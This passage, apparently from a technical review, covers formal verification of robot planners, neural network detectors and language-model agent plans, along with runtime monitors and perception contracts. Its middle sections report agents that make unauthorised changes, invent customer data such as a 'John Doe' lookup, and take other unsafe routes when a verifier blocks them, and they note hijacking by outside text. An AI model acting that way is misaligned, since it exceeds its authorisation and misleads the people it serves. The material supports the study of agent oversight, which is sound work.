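With *T* set to 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up all the spare room. The team approved a network if fog could not raise its *average* error for the lap above that limit, even if the fog's strength varied from one position to the next. They first tried using the single worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

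They then compared the verifier's verdicts with simulated drives at full strength. Leaving out clear weather, where there is no disturbance to check, the results were:

| Road | Training | Approved, stayed in lane | Not approved, left lane | Not approved, stayed in lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear weather only | Fog | Night, low sun | None |
| Highway | All four conditions | Fog, night, low sun | None | None |
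| Arterial | Clear weather only | None | Fog, night, low sun | None |
| Arterial | All four conditions | Low sun | None | Fog, night |

No car driven by a network that passed verification left its lane, though the one on the arterial in low sun used the entire margin. The verdicts matched every drive on the highway, but this is weaker evidence than the arterial results because the team chose the value of *T* by looking at when cars began to leave their lanes on the highway. They note that the highway verdicts would be the same for a fairly wide range of values. On the arterial, they reused the value without adjusting it, and the verdicts matched the drives in four cases out of six.

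In the two mismatches, the verifier did not give approval because some combination of fog or darkness strengths at different positions broke the limit, although no single strength did. Each position in that combination pushed the steering in the same direction. Real fog can be patchy, but the simulator applied it evenly, so no test drive could have included that combination.

When the network trained only in clear weather drove the arterial, full-strength fog produced an average error of 0.69 times the limit and full-strength low sun 0.37 times, so the network would have passed a full-strength check in both conditions. At intermediate strengths, the errors rose to 1.01 and 1.87 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases.

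That can't be the whole explanation, because the car left its lane at full strength, where the average error was supposedly acceptable. Averaging may be the problem, since errors to the left and right cancel out and a short, severe error barely changes the average for a whole lap. The team measured the arterial at 133 positions, one every 1.6 seconds. By their formula, an error ten times the limit would push the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds. If that error lasted for three positions, it would raise the lap average by less than a quarter of the limit. The verifier can therefore correctly prove that the average error stays within the limit even if the car leaves its lane.

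Each verdict took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as a simulated test drive, and covered far more conditions than anyone could test by driving. The study shows that verification can handle a small camera-based driving network, and that much depends on choosing the right property. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths to see whether the predicted failures happen.

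### Why nobody can specify "a person"

To prove that the detector reports every person, a verifier would need *X* to be the set of all images that contain a person. Nobody can define that set in terms of pixels, and a definition that worked would itself be a person detector.

Engineers therefore usually prove that the network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly, because they can define that property. If each of the 3,072 values in a small image can move up or down by one level, there are about 10^1,466 possible images, which is too many to test, though they all look the same to a person. The proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same worker standing one step to the left. And if the detector misses the worker in the original photograph, a verifier could prove that it also misses them in every slightly changed version.

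Enlarging the set of pixel changes isn't a good solution. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set large enough to include a night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could produce. The network may fail on some of those images, which would make the proof fail too.

Another approach is to describe changes in physical terms. One VNN-COMP set covers small camera movements in an indoor scene, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the barrel robot covers in 5 millionths of a second.

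A third option is to use another network in place of the camera. In a VNN-COMP benchmark from researchers at Stony Brook University, an image generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks both networks together, so the properties can be stated in metres instead of pixels, which is much closer to what a robot's owner wants to know. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw, which may not include someone kneeling behind a barrel.

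The fog study shows that substitute images can look similar to the originals to a person and still affect a network very differently. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but their network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

Specification is much easier when a network's inputs have a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state what advice the network should give over a whole range of encounters. Farrell and colleagues say that current challenges include scale and the limited range of properties engineers can express. A new version of the competition's specification language helps a little because it can describe properties that involve several networks, or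 several runs of the same one, but someone still has to define the set of inputs.

### Settling for a probability

When engineers can't prove a property of a network, they can sometimes get a statistical guarantee instead. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, offers a method based on *conformal prediction*. NNV's developers, in a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, say this method works better with large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

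Conformal prediction uses errors measured on known examples to bound the error on the next one. Suppose the barrel robot estimates its distance from people, and engineers record the error in 999 encounters. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th, which might be 0.4 metres. If the next encounter is like the others, its error has at least a 99% chance of being 0.4 metres or less. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it is at most 0.4 metres if it takes one of the first 990.

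The method needs no access to the weights, so the size of the network hardly matters. It also doesn't require defining a person in pixels, because someone measures how far away each person was. The main assumption is that the new encounter comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones. New lighting, new uniforms, a different building or someone trying to fool the camera could break that assumption.

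The 99% is also an average over all encounters. If 1 encounter in 100 involves someone kneeling, the robot could misjudge every one of them and still meet the guarantee. 99% also falls far short of the earlier target of 1 miss in 10,000. To state a bound at that level, the engineers would need at least 9,999 recorded encounters, and with exactly that many, the bound would be the largest error among them.

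NNV's developers apply the idea to a verifier's input set, where the examples can be random variations on one image. That gives a probability for similar random variations, but no guarantee for the worst one. A proof by bound propagation also covers the worst one, but only within its input set.

### Planners and networks compared

The two kinds of proof differ in what they cover as well as in how hard they are to obtain:

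| | Planner with explicit rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers can state requirements in terms of the planner's own beliefs and actions | Clear if the inputs have a physical meaning; for camera images, usually limited to small changes around chosen examples |
| Guarantee | The property holds for every combination of the listed beliefs | The property holds for every input in the chosen set |
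| Scale | Each extra belief can double the work | Each undecided unit can double the work; proofs reach millions of parameters for small image changes, but closed-loop controllers usually have only hundreds of units |
| Blind spot | False beliefs, and situations that nobody listed | Inputs outside the set, which include most ordinary photographs of people |

α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties of trained networks in a single competition, and CORA proved properties of controllers in motion. These results contradict a literal reading of computer scientist Joseph Sifakis's view that engineers cannot verify learned components at all.

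But the tool-builders' results don't refute a more limited version of the claim, because none of those proofs establishes that a network recognises people, or anything else, in ordinary photographs. Ghalan and colleagues say that the main obstacle is modelling the disturbances rather than solving the mathematics. This responds to Sifakis's claim but also concedes much of it. Better solvers would let engineers verify larger networks over larger sets of images, but they would still have to work out which images belong in the set.

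Existing methods also can't yet handle the very large networks used in many real applications, as Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge. Manganaris and colleagues argue that the complexity which made learned robot controllers useful also seems to limit how confident people can be in them.

The comparison may still be unfair to networks, because proofs about planners are partial too. AJPF's proof that the barrel robot never drives while it believes a person is ahead assumes that the robot's perception is correct. If researchers had allowed network verifiers a similar assumption, such as "the image shows a person and the camera works", the verifiers' results would look more impressive. The planner seems easy to verify partly because its designers left the hardest part of the problem to the detector.

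This objection has merit. Much of the planner's advantage comes from its inputs rather than its readable rules. If someone replaced the four rules with a network that took the same three yes-or-no beliefs and had no memory, engineers could verify it completely by running it eight times, however many weights it had. With 20 beliefs they would need about a million runs, which a computer could finish quickly. The rules would still be easier to understand and repair, but engineers could check either one in full.

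The planner still has one advantage, because engineers can state its assumption in a short sentence, "the beliefs about people are true", and look for evidence about it separately. The corresponding assumption for a network is that every image from the robot's camera belongs to one of the sets in the proofs, which is almost certainly false in a working barrel store.

One of the two proofs shows that the robot responds correctly to its beliefs, and the other shows that small changes to certain photographs don't alter the detector's output. Even together, they don't show that when a person steps into the aisle, the robot will come to believe that someone is there. Engineers can state this requirement as a contract between the detector and the planner, but they still need evidence that the detector satisfies its part of the contract.

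## Checking the plans of language-model agents

In the barrel robot, a network reports what is in the aisle and explicit rules decide what to do about it. A language-model agent leaves the decisions to a network as well. Suppose the owner replaces the four-rule planner with a large language model and asks it to inspect barrel 12. It might produce a plan of four tool calls:

1. Ask the door system whether aisle 3 is empty.
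2. Drive to barrel 12.
3. Photograph the barrel.
4. File a report.

Anyone can read this plan, and a simple program can check that the robot asks about an aisle before driving into it. The process that wrote the plan is unreadable, however, because it lies in the model's weights. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) calls the language model the sub-symbolic component of an agent, and an organisation's structured store of facts the symbolic one. It adds that model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models, but that language-model agents lack such models.

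The model checker AJPF could search the old planner exhaustively because the planner had only eight possible combinations of beliefs. A language model reads free text, including every earlier instruction and tool result. At each step it picks one of about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10^100 possible 20-token replies. A finished plan is far easier to check because it is a single object of known length. But a proof about one plan doesn't cover the next, so each new plan needs its own check.

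Engineers can also test the planner on simulated tasks before deployment. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) derived test scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare agents from formal descriptions of each industry's rules. Their scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements they had collected, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on invented user personas. They acknowledge that simulation gives statistical evidence, not formal guarantees.

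### Three stages and 38 studies

The main review of this field is *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026). It divides the work into specification (turning a requirement into logic), verification (checking the plan against it) and enforcement (acting on the result). The reviewers searched six databases in late May 2026 for work published since 2022 and included 38 studies.

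The review also graded the certainty of nine principal claims using GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Seven claims got the lowest grade, "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The two claims graded "Moderate" are that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time and that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. Even these grades are fairly generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", while the review started every claim at "High" and moved down from there.

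The selection of studies is also less systematic than it sounds, because one person did the original screening. When the team repeated the search in September, they found only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten relevant papers that the review had missed, though they were available in May. The review is still a useful overview of the field, but its counts are rough.

### Turning a requirement into logic

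A language model can translate a requirement from ordinary language into logic, and the result usually looks right. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the meaning is right too. They used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which one file lists the possible actions and another describes the starting situation and the goal. Each model had to write the second file from the first and an English description of the task. The tasks came from three toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A program then compared the model's file with a correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same problem.

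Software could parse 96.1% of the files that GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the team had trained for the task did best, at 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues report the range as 24.8% to 34.2% and grade the finding "Very Low".

A comparable mistake in the barrel store would be to turn "photograph every barrel in aisle 3 and return to the charger" into a goal that omits returning to the charger. A standard planner could find a valid plan for that goal, and the robot might run out of battery in the aisle.

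These figures probably understate how accurate translation is now. Both models date from 2024, and many of their errors came from adding type declarations that the action files didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those declarations. The benchmark also tests translations of task descriptions, whereas a safety check needs translations of rules. Dantas and colleagues cite NL2Spec, a tool for translating into temporal logic, which was right 44.4% of the time alone and 86.1% of the time when a person helped resolve ambiguities.

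There is less evidence about newer language models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote grammatically correct formal models, but it remained unclear whether they had the right meaning.

### Rules that cover a whole plan

Many safeguards look at one action at a time, which is a problem for long plans because small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a plan are right is:

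0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step, about two in five of its 50-step plans will contain a mistake. To get 95% of those plans entirely right, it would have to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that errors are independent. Real errors rarely are, since an agent may correct one mistake or let it cause several more.

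Steps can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household agent that turns on the stove to cook dinner and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Neither action is wrong, but the agent must not stay out of the kitchen for long while the stove is on. With a limit of 10 minutes, the rule is:

□¬(stove_on ∧ ¬in_kitchen ∧ minutes_away ≥ 10)

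Other rules connect one tool call to another. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, formalised the policies of a simulated airline, under which an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of it. In slightly simplified notation:

∀*c* ∈ Cancel, ∃*c′* ∈ NotFlown: *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.id = *c*.id ∧ *c′*.result = true

This means every cancellation *c* needs an earlier check *c′* that was on the same reservation and returned "true". Without the same-reservation condition, which is easy to forget, a plan would pass even if the agent checked one reservation and cancelled another.

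Some rules require an agent to do something later. For example, an agent may have to read back every file it writes, which in temporal logic is □(write → ◇ read_back). A safeguard that only approves or blocks individual actions can't enforce this rule, because writing the file is allowed and the agent breaks the rule by never reading it back.

Looking only at the final result isn't enough either. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models that each attempted 201 office-style tasks. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 11.4% of runs, about one in eight of the successful runs, they also made an unauthorised change. Unclear instructions explain much of this, since the share was 4.1% on the 156 tasks with unambiguous instructions.

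*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) warns that an agent can reach its goal after taking an illegal step. Across 1,800 episodes, the paper found little evidence that particular prompts or agent designs made models competent planners. Results varied more between models than between prompts or agent designs.

### What a whole-plan check costs

Checking a finished list of actions against rules like these takes little computation. A program can go through the list once and store only what each rule needs, such as which reservations have passed the check. A list of 500 actions therefore takes roughly ten times as long to check as a list of 50.

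Branches make checking a plan require more computation, because each yes-or-no answer from a tool can double the number of routes, as each extra belief did for AJPF. In the worst case, checking a rule in linear temporal logic takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the rule. Several agents working together also multiply the number of states, so three agents with 100 states each have a million joint states. Dantas and colleagues also note that some questions about what a group of agents can achieve together are undecidable when the agents cannot see each other's internal states, meaning that no algorithm can settle every such question.

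According to the review, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. That range may partly reflect which problems researchers have tried, because a tool called AgentProof checks workflow diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But AgentProof needs the whole diagram in advance, and most agents choose their next action only after seeing the result of the last one.

Soteria avoids listing every route by reasoning about many of them at once. It requires the language model to write its plan as a small program with explicit branches. At each point in the program, Soteria keeps a formula that describes everything known there. If the plan has just confirmed that a booking is at most 24 hours old, the formula includes *hours* ≤ 24, which covers every possible age up to that limit. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks for three kinds of fault: a tool call with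 invalid inputs, a point where the plan gets stuck, and a route that breaks a rule.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a plan that tests the age of a booking but doesn't check for flights already flown. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and the language model uses the error report to try again. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) takes a similar approach with a model checker. It also tracks where data came from, because its main focus is outside text that hijacks the agent. When a plan fails, the model checker returns a sequence of steps that breaks the rule, which helps the agent repair the plan.

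### What enforcement does to task completion

An agent that refuses every request breaks no rules, but it is useless. The *safe success rate* accounts for this by measuring the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues recommend it as the main measure of any enforcement system.

The review's best-known monitoring success is ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues used to cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. They ran a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini in a simulator, recorded 30 runs of each task, and counted how often the agent moved from one situation to another. In the stove example, it went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. ProbGuard uses these frequencies to calculate how likely the agent is to stay safe, given its current situation. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard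 either stops the agent or sends it a warning and a prompt to reconsider.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| Warns the agent below a 90% chance of staying safe | 14% | 48% | 38% |
| Stops the agent below 50% | 21% | 41% | 38% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 3% | 10% | 87% |

The last column assumes that no run counts as both unsafe and completed, which seems right because the two figures add up to 100% without a monitor. Warning the agent worked better than stopping it at the 50% threshold on both measures, but more than a third of the runs with warnings achieved nothing. The review gives task completion as 80.4%, but the actual rate was 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the rate without a monitor.

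The predictions also lack a formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that certifying the accuracy of their household models would take at least 530 recorded runs, but they used 30. The review grades the evidence on this kind of monitoring "Very Low".

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a more discouraging result in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two fairly small open models on 165 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline and shop, using three agent designs and three repetitions, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the simplest design, the model acted directly. In the most heavily supervised one, the same model also made a plan and then checked each proposed action against the company's rules, so the verifier was a language model rather than a formal checker. The verifier returned rejected actions for revision. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal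 anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs.

For one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier blocked 94.1% of rule-breaking actions on the shop's tasks. Even so, the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and company. The review attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes when the verifier blocked them, and it lists "Enforcement reduces SSR", meaning the safe success rate, among its principal claims. The results do not support that claim:

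| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without the verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with it. Total completion barely changed. In this study, the verifier therefore did little to turn unsafe successes into safe ones, even though the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The study does not show that enforcement made safe completion rarer. The review grades that claim "Very Low" too, which seems right.

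The 94.1% figure is also hard to interpret. An audit found invented or unsupported data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs on the shop's tasks, so the verifier and the audit seem to have counted different things. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, and the model looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the simulated shop accepted. A formal rule could require every identifier to come from the customer or from an earlier tool result, and a program could check that without relying on a language model's judgment.

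### Newer results with verified plans

Soteria, published in November 2026, combines rules of this kind with a plan that the agent can fall back on. Dafny checks the plan first, as described above. During the run, a separate monitor checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule. When it blocks one, the agent can look through the remaining steps of the plan for a permitted way forward.

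He and colleagues tried it on 207 tasks with four language models. Two of the three task sets come from a newer version of the airline and shop benchmark in *The Verifier Tax*, and the third has longer tasks that involve files and documents. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, gave these results:

| Tasks | Completed, no enforcement | Completed safely, no enforcement | Completed safely, Soteria | Cost per task, before and after |
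|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Longer tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

With enforcement, agents completed far more of the airline and shop tasks. The three smaller models also improved, though they reached only 35% to 70%. On the longer tasks, Opus completed fewer in total (18.6%, compared with 30.2% without enforcement) but more without breaking a rule.

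Agent-C, an earlier system in the 38-study review, generates a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The loss of task completion therefore seems to depend a lot on whether the agent has something useful to do after a refusal.

The proofs probably explain less of Soteria's success than the label "formally verified planning" suggests. When its parts were added one at a time on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's rate of safe success was 44% with an unverified plan, 46% with verification and 50% once the model could also build its plans from ready-made, verified procedures. Adding the monitor produced the largest gain, raising the rate to 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding rates were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%.

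One reason is that a proof about a plan applies only if the agent follows the plan, and the agent doesn't have to. With verification and ready-made procedures but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke the rules 12 times. Soteria has a strict mode that makes the agent follow its plan, but in normal mode the agent can make any tool call the monitor allows.

### Whether any approach can have all five properties

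Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing approach is sound, complete, scalable, semantically grounded and useful all at once. "Semantically grounded" means roughly that the formal rules capture what people intended. Soteria appeared after their search, so it is a good test of their claim.

Soteria is sound if its rules, its tool descriptions and Dafny are all correct, but it is not complete. In one experiment on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, and the system had to proceed with the other three only partly verified. Soteria is clearly useful for the airline and the shop, but it is doubtful that it scales, since the four models safely completed only 9% to 19% of the longer tasks.

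The method's weakest point is semantic grounding, or how well its formal rules match the written policy. He and his colleagues report no violations, but they count only violations of the formal rules that the monitor enforces, so the design almost guarantees this result. An agent could break a rule that nobody had written down without affecting the score. A language model drafted the rules, and the team checked them against each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per task set. They still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited the results.

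The review's conclusion therefore still holds, but it covers only the studies published so far and doesn't prove that a better method is impossible. The rule-based planner in the barrel robot would also fail the same test, because AJPF's search grows too quickly and nobody can prove that the designers chose the right rules.

The five properties also matter to different degrees. When an incomplete checker can't reach a verdict, a cautious owner can reject the plan. The robot then completes fewer tasks but is no less safe. A badly translated rule is worse because nothing signals the problem. Suppose the owner of the barrel store wants nobody in the aisle when the robot arrives, but the formal rule only requires the door system to have reported the aisle empty earlier. The four-step plan for barrel 12 would pass even if someone walked in a minute after the report.

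## Splitting a system so that each part can be checked by a suitable method

Engineers can check the barrel robot's planner with a model checker and use control theory to prove properties of its motors, but they have to rely mostly on testing for its person detector. The first proposed remedy is to design robots so that engineers can check each part with a method that suits it. They use learning only for tasks that need it, such as recognising people, and write the decisions as explicit rules. They then combine the results for each part using *assume-guarantee contracts*, which state what a component will deliver if its inputs meet certain assumptions.

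### Joining the contracts

The barrel robot might have three contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The camera works and has a clear view of the person | It reports the person while they are at least 3 metres away |
| Planner | The detector reports anyone ahead while they are at least 3 metres away | It orders a stop |
| Motor controller | The order arrives while everyone is at least 3 metres away, the floor is dry, and nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second | The robot is stationary by the time anyone can reach it |

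Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for joining two components in a row. Each component has an assumption A about its input and a guarantee G about its output. The rule needs four things to be true:

1. A₁ → ◇G₁. If the first component's assumption holds, it eventually delivers its guarantee.
2. A₂ → ◇G₂. The same is true of the second component.
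3. The first component's output is the second component's input.
4. G₁ → A₂. Whatever the first component guarantees is enough to satisfy the second component's assumption.

These conditions together imply A₁ → ◇G₂. If a person is in clear view of a working camera, the detector eventually reports them (first condition). The planner receives that report and its assumption holds (third and fourth conditions), so it eventually orders a stop (second condition). Applying the rule again extends the argument to the motor controller.

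The last two conditions catch mistakes that separate proofs miss. The earlier mismatch between `human_ahead` and `person_ahead` would violate the third condition. The fourth fails if the detector's guarantee covers only standing people, because the planner assumes that the detector reports everyone.

"Eventually" is too weak for a robot that has to brake in time, but engineers can replace it with deadlines, which add up along the chain. If the detector takes up to 0.3 seconds and the planner up to 0.1, the order to stop may come 0.4 seconds after the person appears. The robot and the person could get 1.6 metres closer in that time, so the detector would need to see people from at least 4.6 metres away instead of 3. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, which extends the rule, leaves such timing for later stages of development.

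It also adds rules for components with several inputs or outputs. The rule for several inputs assumes that each output persists once a component has produced it. The barrel robot might therefore combine a new route with a two-second-old report that the aisle is empty, although a person could have walked 4 metres since then. Users of the rule have to prevent such mismatches.

### Checking a rover with several methods

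The same group of researchers had already tried using different methods on one robot. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, worked with a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. Ground controllers make most of the real rover's decisions, but a message can take between 4 and 24 minutes to arrive. The researchers gave the simulated rover a Gwendolen agent that patrols a few locations, skips any with high radiation, and avoids opening the arm and mast in strong wind. They used four methods:

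- AJPF checked the agent's decisions, for example that after setting off for a location it eventually believes it has arrived.
- Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria also uses, checked a model of how the agent responds to its surroundings. One property was that the rover does nothing until its wheels, arm and mast are ready.
- A model checker called FDR4 checked the messages between the agent and the hardware, including that every command to the arm eventually gets a reply.
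- Runtime monitors checked that sensor readings met the assumptions in the Dafny model.

The study left the task of linking these results for future work. In the later contract paper, Cardoso and colleagues linked the verification results for a simpler rover that moves around a grid. Its planner must produce routes without obstacles, and its agent must choose the shortest. They verified the planner's contract by theorem proving and the agent's with Gwendolen. They then applied the composition rule twice to show that, if the detection component receives valid input, the agent eventually returns the shortest route.

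The proof of that conclusion also depends on the detection component meeting its contract, which requires it to report an obstacle wherever there is one. The researchers said they would test this component instead of proving it correct, because it might contain machine learning, but they reported no test results.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, in its August 2026 version, gives results for every component of a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store:

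| Component | Contract | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Gives a single position | Code review | The message format allows only one |
| Navigation | Reports arrival when the rover reaches its destination | 47 simulated journeys | The rover stopped 21.4 cm away on average, and 43 cm at worst |
| Agent | Inspects each point, but returns to the entrance if radiation is orange or red | Model checking with AJPF | Verified |
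| Radiation sensor | Labels readings below 120 green, from 120 to below 250 orange, and the rest red | Proof by hand | Proved |

The choice of methods was sensible. Simulation would have been a poor test of localisation, for example, because the simulated sensors had no noise. The navigation result is less convincing. The researchers had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that the component met its contract, but a journey that ended 43 centimetres away clearly exceeded it. An average can't verify a contract that is supposed to hold every time. (The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres must also be a mistake, because the best and worst journeys alone imply at least 3.7 centimetres.)

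This error carries over to the next component. The agent treats a "success" message from navigation as proof of arrival, so AJPF's result would hold even if the rover inspected a spot 43 centimetres from the right one.

The contracts also differ from the original requirements. Under the requirements, the robot should inspect each point unless the radiation is "red", but under the agent's contract it also goes home when the radiation is "orange". The stricter condition may well be better, but the composition rule can't determine that, so somebody has to validate the contracts.

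Joining contracts can also give a weaker result than engineers want. For a different rover, the rules were enough to prove that it recharges fully when required, but not that it never runs out of battery. An earlier method proved the stronger property by taking it as a requirement and checking that the components' contracts implied it.

Contracts let engineers replace one part without rechecking everything. The researchers wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny and verified it against the same contract. For the barrel robot, a newly trained detector would leave the planner's proof intact, but the detector is the part that takes the most work to recheck.

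It is unclear how widely the approach applies. The researchers examined 56 papers from an earlier survey and judged that it would suit the systems in 20 of them. Another 20 involved swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar parts, which the rules don't cover. The researchers applied the rules by hand and linked the contracts to the individual checks informally. None of the four components in the nuclear store used machine learning.

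### Ten chances to see a person

Adding a learned component creates a problem that the composition rule doesn't solve. Suppose AJPF has proved that the barrel robot's planner orders a stop whenever the detector reports a person in time, but tests show that the detector misses a person in 10% of frames. Someone comes into view 7 metres away, and the person and the robot move towards each other at 2 metres per second each. One second passes before they are 3 metres apart. The camera takes 10 frames a second, so the detector has ten chances to detect the person in that time.

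If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses every time is:

0.1^10 = 0.0000000001

If a detector misses a person in 10% of frames and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses them in ten frames in a row is one in ten billion. If the errors are fully correlated, the chance is 10%, because a detector that misses the person once misses them in all ten frames. Two robots could therefore have the same planner proof and the same single-frame score, while one was a billion times more likely to miss someone in all ten frames.

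Whether the whole robot is safe depends on how the detector's errors are related across frames. Neither component's evidence shows this, because the planner's proof takes the detector's report as given and the detector's test score covers each frame separately.

Frames taken a tenth of a second apart look much alike, so the detector's misses are unlikely to be independent. A common cause such as dim lighting can make a run of misses far more likely. Suppose 90% of encounters happen in bright aisles, where the detector misses 2% of frames, and 10% happen in dim aisles, where it misses 82%. The average miss rate is still 10%. If errors are independent within each kind of aisle, the chance of ten misses in a row is negligible in the bright aisles and 0.82^10, or about 14%, in the dim ones. The overall chance is about 1.4%, more than 100 million times the first estimate.

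One solution is to count missed people instead of missed frames. That measures what the owner cares about, but it needs far more test encounters. Another is to model each set of conditions separately, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes. The method uses recorded data from each condition to build a small probabilistic model of how the network performs there. A proof rule then bounds the whole system's chance of error however the conditions vary. The study applied the method to an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways and to a simulated small racing car.

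In the barrel store, this approach would show that dim aisles are the main problem, and the owner could buy better lights. It would still miss any common cause not covered by the chosen conditions. If the detector never recognises people who are kneeling, its errors will be correlated even in a bright aisle.

The problem is probably common. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) observes that most formal approaches represent vision with simple error probabilities and noise parameters. Its own method lets each probability in the model be a range, so engineers don't have to assume an exact value.

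### Contracts for perception

A *perception contract* limits how wrong a perception system can be, rather than how often it is wrong. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for using one to prove that a system is safe. First, the contract must allow every output that the real perception system produces, at least in some relevant part of its environment, which is called conformance. Second, the controller must keep the system safe for any output the contract allows. If both conditions hold, the real system is safe in that part of the environment, because the controller can safely handle every output the perception system produces there.

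For example, a contract for the barrel robot might require its estimate of the distance to a person to be accurate to within 0.4 metres. The robot has to start braking while the person is at least 3 metres away. If it brakes when the estimate falls to 3.4 metres, the true distance is between 3 and 3.8 metres, so the robot brakes in time for every error the contract allows (ignoring delays). A looser contract forces the robot to brake earlier. With possible errors of 2 metres, it would have to brake at an estimate of 5 metres, when the person might be 7 metres away.

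Like conformal prediction, this avoids having to define a person in terms of pixels. Failing to report someone at all would break the contract.

Researchers have used perception contracts on complete control systems. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes earlier work that built the contracts automatically from data and used them to verify several camera-based lane-keeping systems. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues analysed two flight systems, one with 6 dimensions and one with 12. Twelve numbers are usually enough to describe a drone's motion, with three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

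One system had to land an aircraft on a runway and the other had to fly a drone through a series of gates. An algorithm refined each contract using both data and the safety requirement. This produced contracts that engineers could test and a description of the conditions in which the aircraft could land safely and the drone could pass through the gates. The analysis also found conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. This finding is more believable because low sun also caused problems for one of the driving networks that Ghalan and colleagues tested.

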